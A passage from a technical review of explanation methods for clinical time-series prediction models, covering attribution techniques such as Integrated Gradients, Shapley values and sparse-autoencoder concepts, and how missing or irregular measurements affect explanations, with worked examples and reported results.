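In the first operation, SEHM highlighted the period around minute 20, when, according to the medical record, the patient received drugs affecting blood pressure and heart rate. The other two methods missed this period. KernelSHAP highlighted a run of high breathing rates near the end, which were probably an instrument fault. In the second operation, SEHM highlighted minutes 60 to 70, when the patient was waking up, and an earlier rise in blood pressure. The other methods missed the waking period.

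DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP also gave high importance to the end of both operations, when few measurements remained. Li and colleagues treat this as a flaw because sparse data are normal at that stage, but the explanations are faithful on this point if the network used the sparse data. A network can learn from how often staff take measurements, as the model for nine surgical complications did with oxygen saturation. If this network did the same, the two methods were right to highlight the end of surgery, and SEHM's chart left something out, even though it looks more sensible. The same applies to the faulty breathing rates, since an artefact can affect a network's prediction.

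The review suggests that SEHM's explanations are plausible, but it involved only two patients and one reader. Li and colleagues leave a fuller study of how the explanations affect clinicians' understanding to future work.

### Whether the explanation is end-to-end

SEHM's explanation runs end to end in the sense that it connects every raw reading to a contribution, which the attention maps of DeepSOFA and RAIM do not do. But the recurrent layer computes the risk without using the coefficients θ from the linear network that explains it, so SEHM is interpretable by design only as far as the block vectors. Beyond them, its explanation resembles a post-hoc one, except that the explaining network is trained on many patients in advance and does not have to be fitted separately for each.

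Li and colleagues' theoretical guarantees have the same limit. One of them is that a variable with no effect on the prediction gets a coefficient of zero, because its gradient is zero. But a coefficient of zero doesn't show that a variable had no effect. If a patient's lactate is so high that the predicted risk is already close to 100%, a slightly higher or lower value changes the prediction very little, so the gradient for lactate is near zero even though lactate made the risk high.

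Discarding the recurrent layer and predicting directly from g(z) would remove the approximation. The contributions would then add up exactly to the model's output, and the design would resemble RETAIN, in which networks also compute coefficients for a linear sum. Li and colleagues do not report how well g(z) predicts the complications. If it did nearly as well as the recurrent layer, there would be little reason to keep both.

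A model from the year before SEHM already had a recurrent network whose output is an exact sum. Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021), in *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, give each variable its own recurrent unit and prevent the units from exchanging information. The log-odds at time t are

b + w₁h₁(t) + w₂h₂(t) + … + w_D h_D(t),

where h_d(t) is the state of the unit for variable d. There are no attention weights and no second network. Rahman and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital and treatments for unstable circulation in intensive care, and report accuracy comparable to that of leading recurrent models for irregular data.

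The sum gives the exact contribution of each variable, but not of each segment. At 06:30 the invented patient's pressure might contribute 0.8 to his risk, and that number combines the fall before 06:00 with the recovery after it. A chart of the contribution over time would show when it rose, though a rise can also reflect how the unit processes older readings. Keeping the variables separate also prevents the model from treating a falling pressure as more serious when the heart rate is climbing. The variables are fully separate only if the developer also keeps them apart in two smaller calculations, which set the level each state returns to between measurements and how quickly it returns. Rahman and colleagues leave this additional separation optional.

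Two later models, AnchorMoE and TimeSliver, both from 2026, keep the last step linear, so the prediction is an exact sum of segment contributions and no imitating network is needed. Most of the evidence for them comes from general collections of time series, and in AnchorMoE each segment's contribution still depends partly on data outside that segment.

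## Explaining a trained black-box model over time

When a network's last steps are nonlinear, any method that divides its prediction among the segments has to follow a convention. The best-known conventions are Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values. They work for any kind of input, and several methods for time series build on them.

### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Suppose a small model takes two numbers about the invented patient: how far his pressure has fallen (x₁) and how far his heart rate has risen (x₂). On both scales 0 is normal, and negative values don't occur. The model adds the two numbers and caps the sum at 1:

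F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1).

The patient has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The sum is above the cap, so his score is 1 and the plain gradient is zero for both inputs, although they account for the whole score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this problem with Integrated Gradients. The method starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the patient's input x, and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution of input i is

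(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. From a baseline of (0, 0), the sum of the two inputs is 4α, which reaches the cap at α = 0.25. Both gradients are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each averages 0.25. Pressure gets 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and heart rate gets 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

The attributions add up to 1, the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, also helps catch the numerical errors that arise because a computer approximates the integral using gradients at evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the attributions in this example are 0.2 and 0.6, so a fifth of the difference is missing. With 300 points, they add up to 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method usually takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

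Every attribution is relative to the baseline, which according to Zhao and colleagues is usually all zeros or the average input. An input that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero. For example, if the baseline is the average patient, an average lactate gets zero even if it kept the predicted risk low.

Choosing a baseline is harder in models that turn each event in a record into a vector. Yeo and colleagues tried two baselines. The first was a vector of zeros, which represents no event, so the attribution reflects the fact that somebody took the measurement. The second was the vector of a typical value, which limits the attribution to the deviation from that value and gave better removal scores on their models. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, used zeros for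 a model that reads up to 512 events per patient. The model's vector for a laboratory test combines the test with its result, so a single score covers both the decision to order the test and the result.

DeepLIFT also compares the patient with a baseline but needs only one backward pass through the network. For every unit, it divides the change in output by the change in input between baseline and patient, then multiplies these ratios through the layers. In the example, the capping unit's input goes from 0 to 4 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.25 and the attributions are again 0.25 and 0.75.

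However, DeepLIFT's result can depend on the internal layout of the network. A different network could cap the heart rate at 1, add the pressure, and cap the sum. It would give every patient the same score as before, but the ratio is now 1/3 at the first cap and 1/2 at the second, so heart rate gets 3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.5 and pressure also gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw, because two networks that always give the same output should have the same explanation. Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 and 0.75 for both networks. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps between inputs become small.

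### Shapley values and the number of subsets

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. Start with every input at its baseline value, switch the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, and credit each with the change in the prediction when it switches. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

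φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. (How to fill in the others is a choice of its own, and it affects the result.)

In the example, whichever input comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Integrated Gradients made the heart rate three times as important as the pressure, but neither result is an error. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement in their own example and call the preference for one answer somewhat subjective. Such disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment with six attribution methods on four tasks, in which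 the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Exact Shapley values need a prediction for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Sixteen half-hour segments need 65,536 predictions, which take about a minute at a thousand predictions a second. At the same rate, 40 segments, or 20 hours of data, would take about 35 years. The patient's 480 heart rates have about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ subsets, and for the 33,600 values of a long operation, the number of subsets has more than 10,000 digits.

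The usual remedy is to sample random orders. Each order takes about n predictions, so 100 orders take about 1,600 predictions for 16 half hours and 48,000 for 480 minutes. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. In the example, the pressure's credit is either 0 or 1 in each order, so the average over 100 orders is typically about 0.05 away from the true value of 0.5, and halving that error takes 400 orders.

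LIME explains a prediction by regression. It switches off random sets of inputs, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression but weights the samples so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, without averaging over the orders in which inputs can be added. Without further assumptions, such a regression needs at least as many samples as coefficients. This may help explain SHAP's poor results in the MILLET study, where it had fewer samples than time steps to score.

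Du and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients over SHAP for this reason, because the number of runs does not grow with the length of the record. (Each run still takes longer on a longer record.)

Grouping time steps into segments reduces n, but it also changes the Shapley values. Suppose the patient's heart rate score of 3 comes from three readings worth 1 each. If each reading is a separate player, whichever of the four players comes first gets all the credit. The pressure then gets 0.25 and the three heart rate readings get 0.75 together, compared with 0.5 when the heart rate was a single player. Integrated Gradients gives the heart rate 0.75 in both cases. With Shapley values, the segment boundaries can therefore change how important a variable looks, even though the data and the model are the same.

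### Shapley values for stretches of time

TimeSHAP first splits the recording into an older part and a recent part. Because there are only two parts, computing their Shapley values takes just four predictions. TimeSHAP moves the split back in time until the older part contributes almost nothing, and from then on treats that part as one unit. It then uses KernelSHAP to score each recent time step and each variable, and finally the individual values of the high-scoring variables at the high-scoring steps.

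For the invented patient at 04:00, the split would probably stop near 03:00, and TimeSHAP would group the 14 quiet half hours before it into one unit, which saves a lot of computation. But a group's total score can also be near zero when an early warning sign and an early reassuring sign cancel each other, and TimeSHAP would then score neither separately.

WindowSHAP gives each variable one Shapley value per time window. The windows can have equal lengths, overlap, or adapt to the recording by splitting high-scoring windows into shorter ones. Even with half-hour windows, a 600-minute operation with 56 variables has 1,120 variable-window pairs, so WindowSHAP still has to sample.

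### Perturbing segments and learning masks

LIMESegment applies LIME to segments. It places boundaries where the shape of the signal changes, replaces random sets of segments with a background signal, and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Each segment gets one signed coefficient. A linear model cannot show that two segments matter only in combination. If the risk rises only when a fall in pressure follows a climb in heart rate, the coefficients divide that rise between the two segments.

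Dynamask learns a mask that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every value in the recording. Values with a mask near 1 stay as they are, and those with a mask near 0 move towards a replacement. An optimiser adjusts the mask for one patient at a time so that it keeps as little of the recording as possible while the prediction stays close to the original. A penalty also discourages jumps in the mask between neighbouring time steps. High mask values therefore tend to form runs, but the runs have no definite boundaries.

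A recent relative shows the trade-off in a simple formula. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, minimise

average weight + p × max(0, |new prediction − original prediction| − d).

The optimiser can remove anything without penalty as long as the prediction changes by no more than d. A larger change adds a penalty p. Kuschel and colleagues assign the weights to components of a signal, such as the part of an acceleration that comes from movement, instead of to stretches of time. They argue that a highlighted region shows where the important data are but not which property of the data was important.

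Methods that keep as little of the input as possible handle redundant evidence poorly. If three half-hour segments contain the same evidence, keeping one is enough to preserve the prediction, so the mask makes the other two look irrelevant.

### Measuring shifts in the predicted distribution

FIT scores a new observation by how much it shifts the predicted probabilities of the outcomes. It measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The score of variable i at time t is

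D(all data up to t ‖ data before t) − D(all data up to t ‖ data before t plus variable i at t).

Suppose the patient's predicted risk is 10% before the readings at 05:50 and 30% after them. The divergence between these predictions is 0.154. With only the new pressure reading, the risk would be 28% and the divergence from the 30% prediction would fall to 0.001, so the pressure scores 0.153. With only the new heart rate, the risk would be 12%, and the heart rate scores 0.039. The pressure would also score highly if it had lowered the risk by a similar amount, so FIT does not show the direction of an effect.

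FIT also misses delayed effects, because it scores a reading only by how much the prediction shifts when the reading arrives. WinIT removes a variable over a window and measures the effect on a later prediction. The score of a time step is the effect of removing the window that starts there, minus the effect of removing the window that starts one step later. If removing the pressure readings from 05:50 onwards changes the predicted risk at 06:00 by 20 percentage points, and removing them from 05:51 onwards changes it by 17, the reading at 05:50 gets a score of 3. In their standard forms, both methods need another network to generate plausible values for the readings they leave out.

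### Training a second model to match the original

TimeX, the method of Queen and colleagues, trains a second network on many recordings. This network selects parts of each recording and encodes only those parts. It is trained to preserve the relations between recordings in the original model, so that two patients with similar internal vectors in the original model also have similar vectors in the second network. TimeX++ changes the objective to an information bottleneck, which rewards a selection for keeping what predicts the outcome and penalises it for keeping anything else.

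After training, such a network can explain the prediction for a new patient in a single pass, whereas Dynamask has to run a new optimisation. However, the second network introduces an extra approximation. It can match the original on most patients and still select the wrong parts of the input for a particular one.

### CoLaX and the context of a segment

*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole recording to choose which segments to score with the Shapley formula, because the meaning of a short pattern can depend on the rest of the recording.

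CoLaX has its own network, separate from the black box. One part of it learns a set of short patterns and measures how well each one matches at every time step. Another part summarises the whole recording and adjusts the matches to

wₖ Aₜₖ (1 + αcₜ),

where Aₜₖ is the match of pattern k at time t, wₖ is the weight of that pattern in this recording, cₜ is a context signal between 0 and 1, and α sets how much the signal counts. Unbroken stretches above a threshold become segments. CoLaX replaces sets of these segments with straight-line interpolations, records how the black box's prediction changes, and computes a Shapley value for each segment. The final chart shows only the size of each value, without its sign.

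On four artificial datasets with known signals, CoLaX reached an average AUPRC of 0.888 for finding the right time steps. A version that used the same pattern weights for every recording reached 0.637, so adapting to context helps on data where context matters by design. The gain on real ECG recordings was much smaller. CoLaX reached 0.741, compared with 0.723 for ShapeX, an earlier method it builds on, and ShapeX scored higher on separate measures of precision and recall. TimeX++ reached 0.660, TimeX 0.472, Integrated Gradients 0.418, Dynamask 0.328 and WinIT 0.305.

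CoLaX can only score the segments that its own network proposes. It leaves the rest of the recording unchanged and gives it a score of zero. If the black box relies on an artefact that matches none of the learned patterns, the chart will not show the artefact.

The methods differ in whether they return segments or isolated points:

| Method | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Points: a signed score for each value |
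| TimeSHAP | Points: signed scores for recent time steps, variables and some individual values |
| WindowSHAP | Segments: a signed score for each variable in each window |
| LIMESegment | Segments: a signed score for each |
| Dynamask | Points: a mask value for each, smoothed over time |
| FIT, WinIT | Points: a score for each variable at each time step |
| TimeX, TimeX++ | Points: a mask over the individual values |
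| CoLaX | Segments: a score without a sign |

Scores for individual time points can be added up over a half-hour segment, but the meaning of the total depends on the method. With Integrated Gradients, the total is the segment's share of the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. With Shapley values, the total can differ from the score the segment would get if it were treated as a single player. With mask values, the total is not a share of any quantity.

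### The Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder

Yeo and colleagues wanted explanations based on clinical patterns that recur across patients and are localised in time. Their method, the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE), analyses the internal vectors of a trained model without changing the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary. In TI-SAE, each entry is a concept that combines a few variables with up to four time windows, called "islands".

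The dictionary has 1,280 concepts, and the method uses it in four steps:

1. It arranges the model's internal vectors in a grid with a row for each of 48 hours and a column for each variable.
2. Each concept k has a short list of variable weights Wₖᵥ and a direction dₖ. Its activity at hour t is Aₖ(t) = max(0, Σᵥ Wₖᵥ(Hₜᵥ · dₖ) + bₖ), where Hₜᵥ is the internal vector for variable v, bₖ is a constant, and the sum covers only variables with a measurement in that hour. At most five variables have a weight above zero.
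3. For each patient, a small network places four bell-shaped windows along the activity of every concept. A window has the form g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²), with its centre at μ and a width σ between half an hour and 12 hours. The method keeps the 128 highest-scoring of the 5,120 windows and corrects for length, so that long windows don't win merely by covering more activity.
4. A decoder rebuilds the grid from the activity inside those windows, using at most three variables per concept.

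Training minimises the error in the rebuilt grid. Extra penalties keep each concept's windows apart and favour concepts whose variables come from one organ system.

So far nothing connects the concepts to the prediction. A concept can be prominent in the model's internal vectors and have no effect on the risk. Yeo and colleagues therefore train a separate selector, with both the clinical model and the dictionary frozen. It weights the windows according to their timing, activity and variables and a summary of the patient. Its training loss is

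(z_keep − z)² + 0.1 × max(0, 0.5 − c(z_full − z_drop)).

Here z is the original log-odds, and z_keep, z_drop and z_full are the log-odds computed from the selected windows, the remaining windows and both together. The sign c is +1 if the model predicts the outcome and −1 if it doesn't. The selected windows should reproduce the prediction by themselves, and leaving them out should weaken the prediction.

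Yeo and colleagues used 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week. Among their example concepts from the version that predicts death, the one most strongly linked to death combined poor blood flow to the skin, high lactate and a vasoactive drug. The odds of death were 6.6 times as high in patients with this concept as in those without it. Some combinations make less sense, such as a concept for severe acidosis that also included a type of insulin, perhaps only because diabetic patients often had both.

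#### Removal scores on five models

The main test replaced up to half of each patient's events, starting with those an explanation ranked highest. It replaced each event with the patient's nearest value in time for the same variable. The table gives the average change in the prediction over all tasks and both datasets. Two of the five models are the same transformer, with and without pretraining, and the other three are published clinical models.

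| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Rescaled gradients (TSR) | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
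| FIT | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random choice | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE had the highest score on four models but was clearly beaten on STraTS. Yeo and colleagues attributed this to how STraTS combines its layers. STraTS averages the input and output of each layer, which makes the vectors of different variables more alike, and TI-SAE needs them to be distinct. When they retrained STraTS with a standard combination, TI-SAE's score for predicting death on MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, still slightly below Integrated Gradients (0.048) and TSR (0.050).

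TI-SAE's lead also depends on how the events are removed. It came first on only two of the five models when Yeo and colleagues deleted the events, and on only one when they replaced them with each variable's typical value. With typical values, Integrated Gradients came first on three models, perhaps because its baseline consisted of the same values.

The selector has an advantage in any such test because it is trained to find windows whose removal weakens the prediction, while Integrated Gradients and attention weights are not. But the selector alone does not account for the full method's score. When Yeo and colleagues trained it directly on the internal vectors, without a dictionary, the removal score was only 0.038, compared with 0.149 for the full method on the same task.

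#### What the time windows add

Yeo and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by removing them one at a time, using the transformer that predicts death on MIMIC-III. The last column shows how well the explanations matched organ failure as measured by SOFA, the severity score that DeepSOFA also builds on.

| Version | Removal score | Agreement with SOFA (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Full TI-SAE | 0.149 | 0.756 |
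| Without time windows | 0.145 | 0.777 |
| Without grouping by organ system | 0.184 | 0.734 |
| Without the limit on variables | 0.061 | 0.629 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector | 0.155 | 0.568 |

Much of the score comes from limiting the number of variables. The time windows add almost nothing to it, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder without windows scores as well once it has a suitable selector. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in faithfulness does not require their design.

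The benefit of the windows is readability. In one patient's explanation, declining kidney function appears around hour 20, more severe kidney injury around hour 33 and coma around hour 46, whereas without the windows the concepts are active almost evenly throughout the 48 hours. Grouping by organ system also makes the explanations easier to read. Without it, the share of concepts with at least two variables from the same system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, although the removal score improved.

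The timing needs the same caution as in DeepSOFA's map. A window around hour 33 shows when the concept was active inside the model, but some of the evidence may have come from earlier measurements.

#### Ratings by clinicians

A language model named the concepts using their variables, their link to the outcome and data from typical patients. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of these names on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, though they often disagreed about individual names. Some of the lowest ratings went to names that specified a cause the variables could not establish, such as shock due to heart failure. The ratings support the plausibility of the names but do not establish their faithfulness.

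The clinicians also compared written explanations for 50 patients. A language model wrote one version from TI-SAE's named concepts and another from the highest-ranked values of Integrated Gradients. By majority vote, the clinicians rated the TI-SAE version better at identifying clinical patterns for 39 patients and worse for 4, with 7 ties. They rated it more useful for deciding what to do next for 23 patients and less useful for 9. On how faithfully the text matched its source, each version was rated better for 4 patients, with 42 ties. Agreement between individual clinicians was close to chance on patterns and faithfulness.

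Much of TI-SAE's advantage came from the names given to its concepts. Yeo and colleagues repeated the comparison without the names, using a language model as the only judge. With the same judge, TI-SAE had won on clinical patterns by 33 to 15 when the names were included, but the result was 24 to 23 without them. When the language model could first summarise the Integrated Gradients values as patterns of its own, those explanations beat TI-SAE's named concepts by 39 to 11.

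## Missing, irregular and noisy measurements

Most of the models and explanation methods described so far take a complete table as input, with a row for every time step and a column for every variable. Hospital records fill only a small part of such a table. *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series* (Tipirneni and Reddy, 2022) reports an average of 401 measurements per patient for the first day of intensive care in MIMIC-III, spread over 129 variables. An hourly table for that day has 3,096 cells, so on average at least 87% are empty. The developer has to decide what the model receives for the empty cells, and an explanation may then highlight a value that nobody measured.

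Suppose the laboratory measures the invented patient's potassium twice on his first day. It is high at hour 2 (5.8 mmol/l) and slightly low at hour 20 (3.4 mmol/l). A model predicts his risk at hour 24, and its explanation highlights the potassium at hour 11. The table shows what the model received for hour 11 under five ways of handling gaps, assuming the average patient's potassium is 4.2 mmol/l.

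| Method | Potassium at hour 11 | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the last value forward | 5.8 | The test at hour 2 |
| Letting the last value fade | 4.9 | The test at hour 2 and the average patient |
| Gaussian process | 4.5 | Both tests and the average patient |
| Coding gaps as zeros | 0 | None |
| Feeding in timestamped events | No entry | None |

### Filling the gaps

Carrying forward repeats each value until the next one arrives. Hours 2 to 19 all contain 5.8, so one blood test fills 18 cells, and the highlight at hour 11 concerns the test at hour 2. With Integrated Gradients, the test's attribution is exactly the sum of the attributions of its 18 copies, provided that the baseline also repeats one value across those cells. If each copy scores 0.05, the test scores 0.90. With Shapley values, the sum only roughly approximates the test's attribution, because treating the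 copies as separate players changes how the credit is divided.

Moving the whole score to hour 2 can also hide how the model uses the potassium value. The patient was receiving noradrenaline at hour 11, and the model may respond to a high potassium only in patients on such a drug. The highlight at hour 11 would then show something about how the model works, even though the patient's potassium could have been normal at that hour.

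Carrying values forward also breaks one of the two conditions for an exact explanation, which is that a segment's vector depends only on data from that segment. An encoder that processes hours 10 to 12 separately still receives the potassium value from hour 2, because that value was copied forward before the encoder ran.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, let the copied value fade towards the average:

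estimate = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average, with γ = exp(−max(0, wΔ + b)).

Here Δ is the time since the last measurement, and the model learns w and b for each variable. With w = 0.1 per hour and b = 0, γ is 0.41 after nine hours, which gives the 4.9 in the table. The model also receives a missingness indicator for each cell, which is 1 if the cell holds a measured value and 0 otherwise.

GARLIC computes its explanation from attention weights. The GARLIC paper calls the attribution to an unmeasured cell "ill-defined" and describes dividing its score equally among the measured cells of the same variable. The printed formula leaves the shares on the unmeasured cells, apparently by mistake. Equal division would give the test at hour 20 half the credit for hours 3 to 19, although the model filled those cells from the earlier test alone. GARLIC predicted better from the half of the data it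 ranked highest than from a random half, which supports the ranking overall but is too coarse to check the credit given to a single test.

A Gaussian process estimates a variable's value at any time between measurements, with an uncertainty for each estimate. Rosnati and Fortuin (2019) use one in *MGP-AttTCN* to predict sepsis from 24 vital signs and laboratory values. They assume that the correlation between values at times t and t′ shrinks as exp(−|t − t′|/λ). Their model also learns how the variables move together, so the estimate for one variable draws on the others.

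For potassium alone, with no measurement error and λ = 12 hours, the correlation over nine hours is ρ = exp(−9/12) = 0.47. Hour 11 is midway between the two tests, so each gets the same weight, ρ/(1 + ρ²) = 0.39. The estimate is

4.2 + 0.39 × (5.8 − 4.2) + 0.39 × (3.4 − 4.2) = 4.5.

Before the second result arrived, the estimate for the same hour was 4.2 + 0.47 × 1.6 = 5.0. A doctor who looked at the chart at hour 19 and again at hour 21 could therefore see different shading at hour 11, although nothing about that hour had changed.

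MGP-AttTCN draws random curves that fit the measurements and classifies each one. The sepsis score for each curve is a sum of terms αβy, where α weights the hour, β weights the variable at that hour, and y is the interpolated value. The sum is exact once the weights are fixed. Rosnati and Fortuin propose reading the averages of α and β over the curves, but these averages leave out y and don't show how much the curves differ. In the example, the standard deviation of the potassium curves at hour 11 is still 80% of what it would be with no potassium measurements. Showing the spread of each contribution would let the doctor see this uncertainty.

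Five hours before sepsis onset, MGP-AttTCN had an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.635 for an earlier, less interpretable model that also used a Gaussian process. More elaborate methods of filling gaps are not necessarily more accurate. *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026) cites a comparison by Toye and colleagues in which linear interpolation performed best on real clinical signals.

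The method used to fill gaps in the data also affects post-hoc explanations. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) compared Shapley values after different methods had filled the same gaps. Filling with averages or with GAIN, a neural network, tended to distort the importance of variables, and the differences between methods grew with the share of missing data.

### Coding gaps as zeros

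Li and colleagues enter a zero for every missing value in SEHM, the surgical model with attention inside fixed blocks, so that the model can detect the gap. They do not estimate the missing values because estimates become less certain the longer a gap lasts, and because long gaps during surgery can reflect what the surgeons are doing.

They prove that a gap of at least 2C − 1 steps in a variable always produces a zero output for some block of C steps. In the worst case, the gap begins one step after the start of a block, so it covers the remaining C − 1 steps and needs another C to cover the next block. With 30-minute blocks, a 59-minute gap is long enough. A 58-minute gap may not be, since it can cover the last 29 minutes of one block and the first 29 of the next, leaving one reading in each. When a block contains only zeros, its weighted sum is zero whatever the attention weights are, and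 the recurrent layer can learn what such a block means.

Zero coding raised the AUROC for delirium by about 0.02, as much as confining attention to blocks did.

Filling missing values with zero can make them look like true zeros. A urine output of zero is a sign of failing kidneys, but a urine output that nobody charted also enters the model as zero. Many developers first rescale each variable so that its average is zero, which makes a missing potassium value look like a normal one. Adding a missingness indicator resolves the ambiguity but doubles the number of inputs.

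Coding missing readings as zero also hides their influence from the explanation. SEHM calculates each contribution by multiplying a reading by a coefficient, so a missing reading always contributes zero. The chart therefore leaves a gap unshaded even if the recurrent layer based its prediction on it. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have the same limitation when their baseline is all zeros, because a missing reading then equals its baseline.

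### Feeding in the events themselves

STraTS, the model of Tipirneni and Reddy, does without the table. It represents each measurement as a triplet of time, variable and value, such as (2, potassium, 5.8). It converts the three parts into vectors and adds them:

eᵢ = e(variable) + e(value) + e(time).

A transformer then mixes information between the triplets before attention pooling combines them, so the prediction has no exact split. Tipirneni and Reddy also built an interpretable version, I-STraTS, which uses the transformer only to compute the attention weights aᵢ and pools the original vectors. With output weights w, triplet i contributes

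aᵢ(w · eᵢ)

to the log-odds. These contributions, those of age and sex, and a constant add up exactly, much as in RETAIN. An explanation can highlight the potassium at hour 2 or hour 20 but never at hour 11, because no triplet exists for that hour.

I-STraTS, the interpretable version of STraTS, was slightly less accurate than the original. When the models predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of MIMIC-III data, the AUPRC was 0.577 for STraTS and 0.556 for I-STraTS. An ordinary recurrent network reached 0.559 using an hourly table whose gaps were filled with averages, along with missingness indicators and the time since each variable's last measurement. Using triplets made the explanation cleaner, but I-STraTS was no more accurate than a recurrent network given a well-prepared table.

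Tipirneni and Reddy illustrate I-STraTS with an 85-year-old woman who died on her sixth day in intensive care. The model used 380 measurements from the first day and estimated her risk of death at 94%. They ranked the variables by average contribution per measurement, and lactate came second after age. This average doesn't account for how often staff repeated a test. A variable with ten measurements that contribute 0.05 each adds 0.5 to the log-odds, but it ranks below a variable with two measurements that contribute 0.175 each, which adds only 0.35.

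Recurrent networks can also process measurements in order and account for the time between them. Das, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, survey such designs. One design splits the network's memory into long-term and short-term parts and multiplies the short-term part by 1/ln(e + Δ), where Δ is the elapsed time in hours. After 18 hours, a third of that part remains. This design handles uneven timing without inventing values, but it doesn't score individual measurements, so the explanation has to come from another method.

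### When ordering a test is the signal

Doctors usually order a test because something worries them, so the existence of a result can predict an outcome whatever the result is. This is called informative missingness. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) notes that measurement also tends to depend on how ill the patient is. Staff test less once a patient recovers, so values carried forward may be too abnormal on average.

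The pattern of testing can be highly predictive. *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (Nie, Wu and Kuo, 2026) predicted sepsis in 40,336 intensive care records. Boosted decision trees that received only missingness indicators reached an AUROC of 0.942. The raw data raised this by only 1.6 percentage points. Summaries of the measured values, such as their mean and spread, reached 0.900. Some of the indicators' success may come from the length of the records, since each label covers a whole record and the indicators can also show where it ends.

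Missing tests can affect the outcome labels too. Sepsis requires a rise in SOFA, the organ failure score. Rosnati and Fortuin counted unmeasured components as normal because a clinician had told them that doctors usually measure a value they expect to be abnormal. This rule gave them 7,936 sepsis cases, compared with 1,797 under an earlier rule that calculated no score if a component was missing.

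Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) concluded in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* that their models appeared to attend to proxies for clinicians' decisions. They used up to 14 days of data from each of 56,841 stays in MIMIC-III to predict sepsis, heart attacks and treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin. The AUROCs for next-day predictions were 0.876, 0.823 and 0.833. In one patient with a heart attack, attention focused on nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain. Before an episode of sepsis, it focused partly on the antibiotic ceftriaxone, and before vancomycin treatment, partly on cefepime, another antibiotic. A doctor who has just prescribed ceftriaxone already suspects an infection and learns little from an alert based on that prescription.

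Their data preparation may have encouraged this. They filled gaps with the median and, to remove recording errors, replaced every value above the 95th percentile with the median too. A patient's worst lactate could therefore reach the network as a typical value, while each drug remained a clear yes or no. The attention weights are also hard to compare between drugs and measurements, because the weights for each variable add up to one over the stay. A high weight for nitroglycerin on one day means that the model gave that day more weight than other days for nitroglycerin, not that nitroglycerin mattered more than blood pressure.

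The potassium example shows why a score for a measured value cannot separate the order from the result. Suppose one model adds 0.8 to the log-odds whenever somebody tests potassium. Another ignores the order and adds 0.5 for every mmol/l above 4.2. For the test at hour 2, both add 0.8, since 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. An explanation that gives the test a single score of 0.8 is correct for both models, but a doctor would read it as a warning about high potassium in either case. Two changes to the record tell the models apart:

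| Effect on the log-odds | Model that uses the order | Model that uses the value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect: delete the test | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effect of the value: keep the test but set the result to 4.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
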